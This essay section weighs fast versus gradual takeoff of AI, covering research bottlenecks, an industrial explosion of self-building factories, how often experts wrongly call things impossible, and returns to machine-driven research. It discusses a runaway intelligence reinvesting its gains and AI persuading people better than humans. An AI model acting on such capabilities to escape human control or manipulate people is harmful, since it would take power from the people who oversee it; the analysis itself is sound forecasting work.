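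Kelly's argument is strong against the two-day scenario, which leaves no time for anything to go wrong. But his remark about physicists goes too far, because better thinkers may find something new in old data and choose experiments that settle more questions at once. Thought can replace experiments more often in some fields than in others. Kelly himself expected a superintelligence to speed up science and to ask questions that no human would ask.

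### Marginal returns to intelligence

A more quantitative version comes from the head of the AI company Anthropic. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to production. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence, and lists five things that could limit its value:

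- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, hardware and people;
- a lack of data;
- complexity and chaos, which make some things unpredictable;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- the laws of physics.

He treats only the last of these as absolute. Over time, intelligence would find ways round the others, for example by inventing a test on cells to replace a test on animals, or by building a bigger particle accelerator.

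Amodei guesses that such an AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argues that much of the field's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei therefore thinks that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

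The evidence is only suggestive. Scientists who make one great discovery also get better laboratories and students, which help them make the next. CRISPR's success was recognised only afterwards, and someone looking for such a discovery in the 1980s would also have had to examine many other facts that have led nowhere.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both require a speed-up of at least a hundred times. His explanation is that experiments impose a constant delay, however many projects run at once. Suppose an advance takes four rounds of experiments lasting six months each. Nobody can complete it in a year, but a thousand laboratories can complete a thousand such advances in two. Working in parallel therefore gets round the bottleneck when projects don't depend on each other's results, but not in a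 long chain where each step needs the one before.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to clinical trials. Many are slow because the average new drug barely works, so researchers need a large study to detect its effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked very well, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Treatments for ageing would be harder to test. He suggests that AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years, but admits that researchers might not know within the decade whether it had. People would need to live that long to prove it, unless researchers found a reliable early sign of slower ageing.

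### Invention and diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what happens after a discovery. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates four processes. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of its use. A disruptive technology may spread only after firms change their structure and governments change their laws, so rapid invention need not change society equally quickly.

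In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. According to the slides, people used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, although a much larger share of people had tried it.

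Diffusion is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, and that these systems often failed in real use. Self-driving cars have also taken much longer than their developers expected, because roads produce many unusual situations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields.

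Slow diffusion is good evidence about when ordinary people will notice a change, but weaker evidence about whether a machine will do something thought impossible. A feat has to happen only once to refute the belief that nobody can do it. The Wright brothers showed in 1903 that a powered aeroplane could carry a person, even though mass air travel took another half century. Diffusion limits a runaway intelligence mainly when it depends on other people adopting its work. A new cancer drug needs doctors and patients, while a better chip design method needs one willing company and a factory.

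### Ways round a bottleneck

People who expect a fast takeoff say that the gradualists treat present methods as permanent. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks he lists. The commenter also objects that Amodei neglects AI with far more capability and computing power than the system he describes. Amodei addresses this in a footnote. He expects AI to improve itself, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because the factors that limit an intelligent machine would also limit a more intelligent one.

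A single step that nobody can shorten is enough to set a minimum time for a project. But that minimum may be a week, and a gradualist who claims it is ten years has to say which step takes so long and why no faster method would work.

A machine can also save time by using more equipment. Suppose a project takes five rounds of experiments, with ten options in each, and the result of each round determines what to try in the next. If the steps can be combined in a single trial, a laboratory could test every combination at once and finish in one round, but it would need 100,000 trials instead of 50. Each round added to the original project would multiply the number of parallel trials by ten.

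A partial speed-up would also be enough to make most forecasts wrong. Even if a tenth of all research time could not be shortened, 300 years of expected work would shrink to about 30 if the rest took almost no time.

### Factories that build factories

How much time a machine could save by using more equipment depends on how quickly it could get that equipment. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tried to estimate this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect physical production to start growing later than the intelligence explosion, and to grow more slowly, because building robots takes longer than copying software. They divide this growth into three stages.

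In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Better direction might make individual workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as office jobs disappear. Together these changes would raise output roughly tenfold within a few years. The estimate for individuals assumes that workers' ability follows a bell curve. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* passes on David Manheim's objection that the gain could be much larger if the best workers are many times better than the average.

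In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that, with present physical technology, this stock could double about once a year. One of their methods compares American manufacturing's annual output with the value of its buildings and machines. The output is worth about half as much, so the sector would need roughly two years to make a copy of itself. They expect better management by AI to shorten this.

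The third stage is nanotechnology. Smaller things generally reproduce faster. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, and from these figures Hadshar and Davidson take days or weeks as a limit on how fast machines might double theirs. The commenter on LessWrong objects that evolution need not have found the fastest design, so machines might beat that limit. It is at least as serious a worry that machines would be slower. A fruit fly cannot build a chip factory, and a machine that can may have to be much more complicated and therefore take longer to copy.

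Production could accelerate between the stages because manufacturers learn as they build. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, and robots double once a year at first, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on, for a total of six years. This is the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's series, and it has the same weakness of assuming that learning continues at a constant rate over many doublings. It also assumes that every kind of equipment gets cheaper together, and Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that one kind that didn't could hold back the rest. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill nevertheless discuss the case for weekly doublings.

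The firmest calculation about the second stage comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and most of the output went into more machines. With the production methods of 2017 and no new technology, physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. That reason would disappear once factories could make workers, as Hanson suggested in his 1998 remark about reproduction.

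Binder uses the same arithmetic to answer the argument from bottlenecks. If humans must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people, because those who did the other nineteen can move to the one that remains. This works for jobs that most people can learn, but less well for a task such as approving new reactors, which a government may not want to entrust to twenty times as many people. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, since a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours.

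His result is a maximum rate for an economy that is already automated. In his model of the transition to that economy, overall production takes several years to double, and electricity supply takes about four. Even this optimistic forecast is much slower than Vinge's "month or two". But if output doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years. That would pay for Kelly's colliders and for a great many experiments in parallel, although experiments that follow mice into old age would still take about two years.

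### What the gradualists concede

Three writers who dispute the timetable accept that most of the predicted capabilities will eventually arrive. Max More thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, but did not think them impossible. Kevin Kelly saw nothing in the universe to prevent a machine as smart as a person, and thought a smarter one probable. Dario Amodei expects most diseases to disappear.

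Narayanan and Kapoor concede less. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later restatement, says that the many steps between capability and social impact would remain even if AI improved itself, so their timetable does not depend on AI staying weak. They also doubt the usual idea of superintelligence. Stephens, in a post also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, quotes their outline of the original essay, where they call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized". So they do not simply expect the same feats at a later date.

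Vinge's figure of a million years depends on the timetable. Amodei's main estimate is that research would go about ten times faster, which would fit 1,000 years of progress into a century. Even the hundredfold to two-hundredfold speedup he is open to would give at most 20,000 years. So if the gradualists are right, Vinge's figure is at least 50 times too high. A delay does much less to weaken Vinge's other claim, about things people thought would never happen.

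Some delays, however, have no fixed length. Amodei gives supersonic flight as an example of a technology that worked but had little impact because of regulation or misplaced fears. Passengers could fly from London to New York in about three and a half hours until Concorde retired in 2003, and for the next two decades no airline offered anything as fast. A machine could know how to do something and never get permission. Amodei points out that this constrains only an AI that does not want to break the law or harm people.

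## How reliable are human judgements of impossibility?

The argument from search depends on how often people are wrong about what cannot be done. The example of a thousand judgements used an invented error rate of one in 200, which needs to be checked against real judgements.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected some of the worst judgements of impossibility and sorted them into two classes. In a *failure of nerve*, someone has all the relevant facts but doesn't accept the conclusion they lead to. In a *failure of imagination*, the person doesn't allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. The website Fabius Maximus reprinted two of the book's chapters in 2017.

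### Failures of nerve

Clarke's purest example is a 1926 paper by Professor A. W. Bickerton, who argued that nothing could be shot to the Moon. Bickerton calculated that leaving the Earth takes 15,180 calories per gram, while nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. Both figures are about right. But the explosive doesn't have to leave the Earth, so the comparison shows only that each gram of cargo needs at least ten grams of nitroglycerine.

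Fifteen years later the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke found nothing wrong with the mathematics, but Campbell had assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity near the ground. The rocket that took people to the Moon in 1969 weighed roughly a quarter of a ton for each pound that came back.

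The most famous case is Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in McClure's Magazine, Newcomb (1901) wrote that an aircraft able to carry even one man would need "some new metal or some new force". His main reason was the square-cube law. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area. Small machines therefore fly best, and Newcomb expected the first successful one to be built by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

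The square-cube law is correct. But lift also grows with the square of the speed, so the doubled machine, which needs twice as much lift from each square metre of wing, can get it by flying 41 per cent faster. In a later version of his argument, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb accepted that a surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second, but objected that the pilot could never slow down to land. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had already made some two thousand glides in the 1890s and landed after nearly all of them. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could escape the square-cube law by changing the design instead of enlarging it, and Newcomb agreed.

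He had also specified that a sheet of the metal he wanted, twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, should weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. Aluminium nearly meets the weight, at about 1.1 tons, but is far too floppy. The Wright brothers got their stiffness from geometry, by bracing two cloth-covered wings against each other with struts and wire. Their whole aircraft weighed about 275 kilograms without its pilot and flew on 17 December 1903, 27 months after the article.

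In his best-known sentence on flight, Newcomb claimed only that it was impossible in practice with "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force". He thought the twentieth century might discover new ones. His mistake was to say that this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact, when he had examined only a few designs.

### Failures of imagination

Clarke thought the second class less blameworthy. His first example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could learn the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but never their chemistry. In 1859, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element absorbs its own set of colours, so astronomers could identify elements in the Sun from its light. Clarke writes that no one could have imagined the spectroscope. That is too generous, because Joseph von Fraunhofer had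 mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight by 1815. Astronomers had the evidence but couldn't yet interpret it, and in such cases it is hard to tell which of Clarke's two failures occurred.

The other case is Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus. At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, he reviewed 25 years of work on changing one element into another. The report in Nature, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), ends its account of the talk with a warning that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine". The Times also reported the remark without qualification, in a version that Today in Science History reproduces. In the New York Times version, Rutherford limited the remark to the means and knowledge then available.

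With that limit, Rutherford was right that it was a practical impossibility. The newest method in 1933 was to fire protons at a target such as lithium. A lithium nucleus that splits releases about 17 million electronvolts, over thirty times the energy of a proton accelerated through 500,000 volts. But nearly all the protons miss. If one in a hundred million hits, the beam uses about three million times as much energy as the splitting nuclei release.

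Without the limit, Rutherford's claim meant that no transmutation would ever yield power, which was false. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron can split uranium. The split releases more neutrons, so one reaction can set off the next. Enrico Fermi's team started the first chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's talk.

Some of this could have been foreseen in 1933. The *Nature* report predicted that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". Soon after reading about the talk in a newspaper, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction, though he didn't know which element would sustain one. A better thinker could have corrected Newcomb using facts already in print, but probably no one could have fully corrected Rutherford that way, because someone still had to find out what uranium does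 when a neutron hits it.

Clarke's First Law, which he drew from Rutherford's example, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and "very probably wrong" when he calls it impossible.

### Refusals that held

Elderly scientists have also been right about impossibility. In 1775 the French Royal Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. Jacob (2005), in *The Banning of Circle Squaring by the French Royal Academy*, asks whether the decision was authoritarian. It was at least a gamble, because nobody could prove the task impossible until Ferdinand von Lindemann did in 1882. The Academy also refused proposals for perpetual-motion machines, some seventy years before physicists established the conservation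 of energy. The Academy had only presumed that both were impossible, but later work confirmed it, and nobody has done either in the two and a half centuries since.

The judgement that faster-than-light signalling is impossible was tested more recently. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment, which timed neutrinos on a 730-kilometre trip from Switzerland to Italy, reported that they had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Many physicists said at once that there must be a mistake. Early in 2012 the team found a badly connected optical fibre in its timing system, and later measurements agreed with the speed of light. The doubters were right, although they had rejected a careful measurement before anyone knew what was wrong with it.

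### Which judgements people remember

Newcomb also rejected some ideas correctly, though these cases are rarely quoted. In 1901 he mocked an expedition, paid for by Congress, that had tried to make rain in Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky. In 1906 he dismissed the idea of a thin-shelled balloon with no air inside, because no known substance could withstand the outside pressure, and nobody has flown one since. His article's main point was that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is bad reasoning. He was right about that too, although he applied the point to flying machines, which proved to be possible.

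People have even exaggerated Simon Newcomb's mistake. The remark most often attributed to him calls flight by heavier-than-air machines "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but according to Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, it always circulates without a source. The same page quotes an article of October 1903, two months before the Wrights flew, in which he thought it "quite likely" that the new century would see forces able to carry people from continent to continent.

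This selection can make experts who are nearly always right look very unreliable. Suppose scientists reject 1,000 proposals and are wrong about 20 of them. Writers remember half of the mistakes but only one in a thousand of the correct rejections. A book of the remembered cases will then contain ten mistakes and about one correct rejection, and its readers will conclude that a scientist who says "impossible" is very probably wrong. Clarke's First Law may therefore fit the cases he collected but poorly predict whether a new rejection is mistaken.

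The historian George Wise compared American predictions made between 1890 and 1940 with what happened (*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, 1976). Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical expertise in general helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. Predictions of no change were no less accurate than predictions of change. If experts' typical mistake were to say "no", the predictions of no change should have done worse. But expecting no change is a weaker claim than calling a change impossible, so Wise's result tests Clarke's law only indirectly.

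### Marking old forecasts

Marking every forecast on a complete list avoids the problem of selective memory. In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts mark each item independently, from 1 for "a truly remarkable prediction" to 5 for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower.

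*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) rates about 45 per cent of the forecasts it examines as accurate. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business. The lowest-rated were human hibernation for months or years and nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the hundred items to come true, and half that many did. He rejects a weaker reading because they gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five", to a second list of "less likely" possibilities. That range goes up to about 83 per cent, so the items on the main list should have been likelier than that. However, some items were so vague that the judges disagreed about them,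 and nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell whether anyone else would have done better.

Albright also grouped the forecasts into nine fields. About four-fifths of those on computers and communications had come true, but fewer than half had in each of the other fields. The economist John Kay (1998) similarly concluded in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone in 1966 who projected the existing pace of change would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicines than occurred, and would have underestimated only electronics. He added that some missing inventions, such as automated grocery stores, were feasible but unwanted.

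Forecasters score better when they grade their own predictions. Ray Kurzweil counted 78 per cent of one set of his predictions as entirely correct and 3 per cent as wrong.

Most of the errors on Kahn and Wiener's list came from expecting too much, the opposite of Newcomb's error. Early writers on runaway intelligence also expected too much. In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, though his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed. A history of experts who too often called things impossible is therefore incomplete without the experts who too often predicted things too early.

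### Sudden jumps

Another way to look for surprises is to measure how abruptly technology has advanced. The research group AI Impacts did this to learn whether progress in AI was likely to jump, as its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 technological trends. She and her colleagues measured each jump in years of progress on the earlier trend. Ten events clearly equalled more than a century of progress, and five clearly equalled between ten years and a century. Another 48 seemed to equal at least ten years, but the earlier record was too uneven to be sure.

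Most of the ten large jumps were not things people had believed impossible. For example, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the *Great Eastern*, which ran at a loss for years, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because Brunel thought such a ship would be a good idea.

Anyone who followed rockets could have foreseen that the first intercontinental missile would break the speed record for military payloads by a wide margin, because an unpowered missile has to travel at about 8,000 miles an hour to cross the Atlantic. Yet Vannevar Bush, who had directed American war research, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate missile of that range was "impossible for many years" (quoted by Clarke). He was claiming only that it was impossible in practice, and nobody proved him wrong for nearly twelve years. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile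 in August 1957, although early missiles were much less accurate than the kind Bush had described.

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. A 1957 theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature. A related material passed 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The theory still explains ordinary superconductors, but the supposed limit had depended on further assumptions about which materials could superconduct and how.

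The other was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong. How many years of progress that represents depends on how one extends the earlier trend:

- If explosives gained the same amount of strength every thousand years, the jump was worth about three million years.
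- If they became four times stronger every thousand years, it was worth about 5,600.

Physicists built the atomic bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, so Vinge's million years of progress is not absurd for a single measure such as explosive power. But his claim was about technology as a whole, and nothing else improved that much in 1945.

Grace's ten events don't show how often such jumps happen, because the group looked mainly at cases that someone had already suggested. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong essay, examines a different sample of 50 technologies and finds 12 big jumps. Its author guesses that a third of these would survive closer study, or 4 in 50, and suspects that even this is too high.

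### Forecasts about AI

Experts on AI have recently underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), published by the institute, reports that experts had put the probability of this happening by 2025 at 8.6 per cent and superforecasters at 2.3 per cent.

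Nobody in this exercise said "impossible". A forecaster who gives a 2.3 per cent chance to each of forty unrelated events should expect about one to happen. The superforecasters did badly on this question, and worse than the experts, but a single question can't prove that they were careless.

Progress since then has been even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best system solved about 5 per cent of the problems in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published after finding errors in many of the originals. But no plausible correction would account for a gap that large.

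The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress. In its June 2026 survey, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was still 2050. Nobody can check that forecast yet. The survey's definition also requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more than an examination with known answers tests.

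Stronger claims about mathematics still need checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, the one behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For those, the main remaining question is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The others need human readers, and OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that they could contain errors. It is too early to count the unchecked results as machine achievements. Even if they all hold, most will answer open problems, which mathematicians had found very hard but had not declared impossible.

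### Two predictions made to be tested

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor presumed that something was impossible and were specific enough that an experiment could prove them wrong. They expected AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially against teams of forecasters with simple software, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that people already come close to the best performance these tasks allow, so extra intelligence has little room to help.

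The most relevant evidence on persuasion comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The paper reports that AI systems persuaded people better than debating champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This refutes the broad belief that skilled people are about as persuasive as anyone can be, but it doesn't quite refute the prediction. People usually lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, and they often give to charity willingly, so a donation need not be against the donor's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had made that objection before the new result, about an earlier experiment in which an AI asked people to give up a £20 bonus, so they didn't invent it to save their prediction. But their prediction has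 become less likely, because a persuader who is three times better at getting donations will probably have some advantage in worse causes too.

A direct test would require persuading people to do something that harms them, which no ethics committee should allow at a serious scale. Researchers could instead offer volunteers a choice with a known correct answer, such as between two savings plans, and compare how often an AI and a professional salesman persuade them to choose the worse one. The volunteers would risk only money that the researchers had given them, and the researchers could make up any losses afterwards.

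Forecasting is easier to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually compares language models with human forecasters using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. Extending the trend in a straight line, it expected the models to match the superforecasters in late 2026, give or take a year or so.

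The prediction was holding at that point, but the result is a year old and the best models have changed several times since. The test also differs from the prediction. Its questions include economic statistics and other series of numbers as well as political events, and a program may be better at extending a series than at judging an election. The human score also does not come from a team working together with software, the opponent Narayanan and Kapoor chose for the hardest version of their claim. A model that only matched the superforecasters would not disprove the prediction, because it would not have meaningfully outperformed them.

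### In which sense the experts were wrong

The cases sort as follows:

| Judgement | Sense of "impossible" | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 1901: no aircraft for one man without a new metal or force | Practical | Wrong after 27 months |
| Bickerton, 1926: nothing can be shot to the Moon | Presumed, though argued from physics | Wrong after 33 years |
| Campbell, 1941: a million tons of rocket per pound | Practical | Wrong by a factor of a million or more |
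| Bush, 1945: no accurate intercontinental missile for many years | Practical | Right for at least 12 years |
| Comte, 1835: no chemistry of the stars | Presumed | Wrong after 24 years |
| Rutherford, 1933: no power from transmutation | Practical or presumed, depending on the newspaper | Right about proton beams, wrong about neutrons |
| Theory of 1957: no superconductor above about 30 kelvin | Presumed | Wrong after about 30 years |
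| No squaring the circle, no perpetual motion | Presumed in 1775, physical since the nineteenth century | Held |
| No signal faster than light | Physical | Held |
| Forecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely | Practical, and only a low probability | Wrong |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: no clear AI lead in the two tasks | Presumed | Not yet tested in the form they chose |

The list is too selective to give an error rate, but it shows where the errors arose. Bickerton's physics and the square-cube law were both sound, but in each case the expert had added a premise about how people would have to achieve the feat, such as by carrying the explosive along or enlarging one design. A powerful search would be good at checking such premises.

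By 1890 chemists had excellent evidence that no element ever turns into another, and most would have called this a law of nature. The discovery of radioactivity showed that they were wrong. According to the *Nature* report, Lord Kelvin was ready to accept in 1904 that radium changes into other elements, but in 1907 he again found the evidence unsatisfactory. In 1919 Rutherford fired helium nuclei into nitrogen and produced hydrogen nuclei. The nitrogen, with mass 14 and charge 7, had absorbed a helium nucleus of mass 4 and charge 2 and emitted a hydrogen nucleus of mass 1 and charge 1, leaving oxygen with mass 17 and charge 8.

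The chemists had tested their law thoroughly, but only within a narrow range of energies. A chemical reaction involves a few electronvolts per atom, while Rutherford's particles carried several million. So experts have been wrong at least once about something they would have called physically impossible, because nobody had tried it at high enough energy. The conservation of energy survived the same discoveries, although in 1906 Newcomb thought that radium "almost" embodied perpetual motion.

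Physicists have tested the light-speed limit over a much wider range of conditions. The Large Hadron Collider gives protons about 7,000 times the energy they have at rest, and they still travel slightly slower than light. If relativity has an exception, it probably occurs only in conditions that no experiment has reached, and to use it, a runaway intelligence would first have to create those conditions or find them in nature.

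## Does research done by machines keep accelerating?

Correcting a mistake like Newcomb's takes research, which must keep getting faster to compress centuries of progress. How far a runaway intelligence could go in a given time therefore depends on *r*, the returns to research, which is the number of times output doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. When machines do the research, the relevant output is how much research a given stock of computers can do.

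The factor *k* from the doubling series measures the same thing. If each doubling of output needs *k* times as much research as the last, then over a long run the total research done also grows by a factor of *k* with each doubling. So

*r* = 1 / log₂ *k*,

and *r* is above 1 when *k* is below 2.

Suppose machines take over and need one year to double the efficiency of their own software. If *r* is 2, *k* is about 1.41. The next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research, but the machines now do twice as much research in a year, so they finish in eight and a half months. The one after that takes six months, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 3.3 years. If *r* is 0.5, *k* is 4. The second doubling takes two years, the third takes four, and a thousandfold improvement takes 1,023 years.

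Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that such models describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because they count how many researchers of a fixed quality the computers can run. He treats this as something like a lower bound, since the machines could also spend their time learning to think better. Nobody has a good model of that, so we can use *r* to test the argument from speed but can learn little from it about quality superintelligence.

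### Tools that improve tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the blog posts in which the two had argued about such loops in late 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve the set further, and keep the results to itself until it can undersell most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools that help improve other tools are nothing new, and Hanson thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

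The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern computers would have helped Engelbart much. A tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

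Yudkowsky replied that he put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input and how much each success helps with the next. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A mouse saves an engineer some time but doesn't improve the engineer's brain. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about loops in which people do most of the thinking, but weak evidence about machines that do all of it. Such machines would still need the thousands of small insights, but they could form their own community by running many copies of themselves.

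The debate was mainly about whether one small team could pull ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky kept the strong claim about what a runaway could do, because he thought the innovation should rank with the arrival of human brains. Hanson made a weaker claim. He expected machine minds to make the world economy double in between a month and a year, but he thought this growth would be spread across many firms and come from many ordinary improvements.

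### Whether the gains shrink

Chalmers's 2010 argument depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent better than its designer, the 25th is more than ten times as good as the first designer. But if each percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the machines level off at about 2.65 times the starting point.

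Chalmers answered the worry about shrinking gains. He expected a 10 per cent improvement to bring breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent, citing Alan Turing as evidence. Turing, he argued, was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have done what he did, so the example concerns a talent for design, not general intelligence.

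Thorstad is right about the evidence, because Chalmers gave a reason to think that gains could start large but none to think they would stay large. Chalmers still kept the strong claim, within the limits of physical law. The machine he had in mind was as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, and it would presumably do many things that people think impossible.

In 2013 Yudkowsky used the example of the first nuclear reactor to show how much can depend on a small difference. The reaction in Fermi's pile depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to on average. Below 1, any burst of neutrons dies away. Fermi pulled out a control rod until the average reached 1.0006, and the neutron count then doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came from fission products that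 took time to break down. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to bring the average to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky described three outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", results grow only with the logarithm of the work. A thousand units of work improve the machine by 6.908 units, reinvesting that improvement raises the total to 6.915, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. Millions of copies of von Neumann would achieve little more than a single copy would. In an "intelligence combustion", machines join the world economy and gradually raise its growth rate. In an "intelligence explosion", a machine reinvests its gains so fast that it soon carries out the protein-ordering plan that Kelly criticised.

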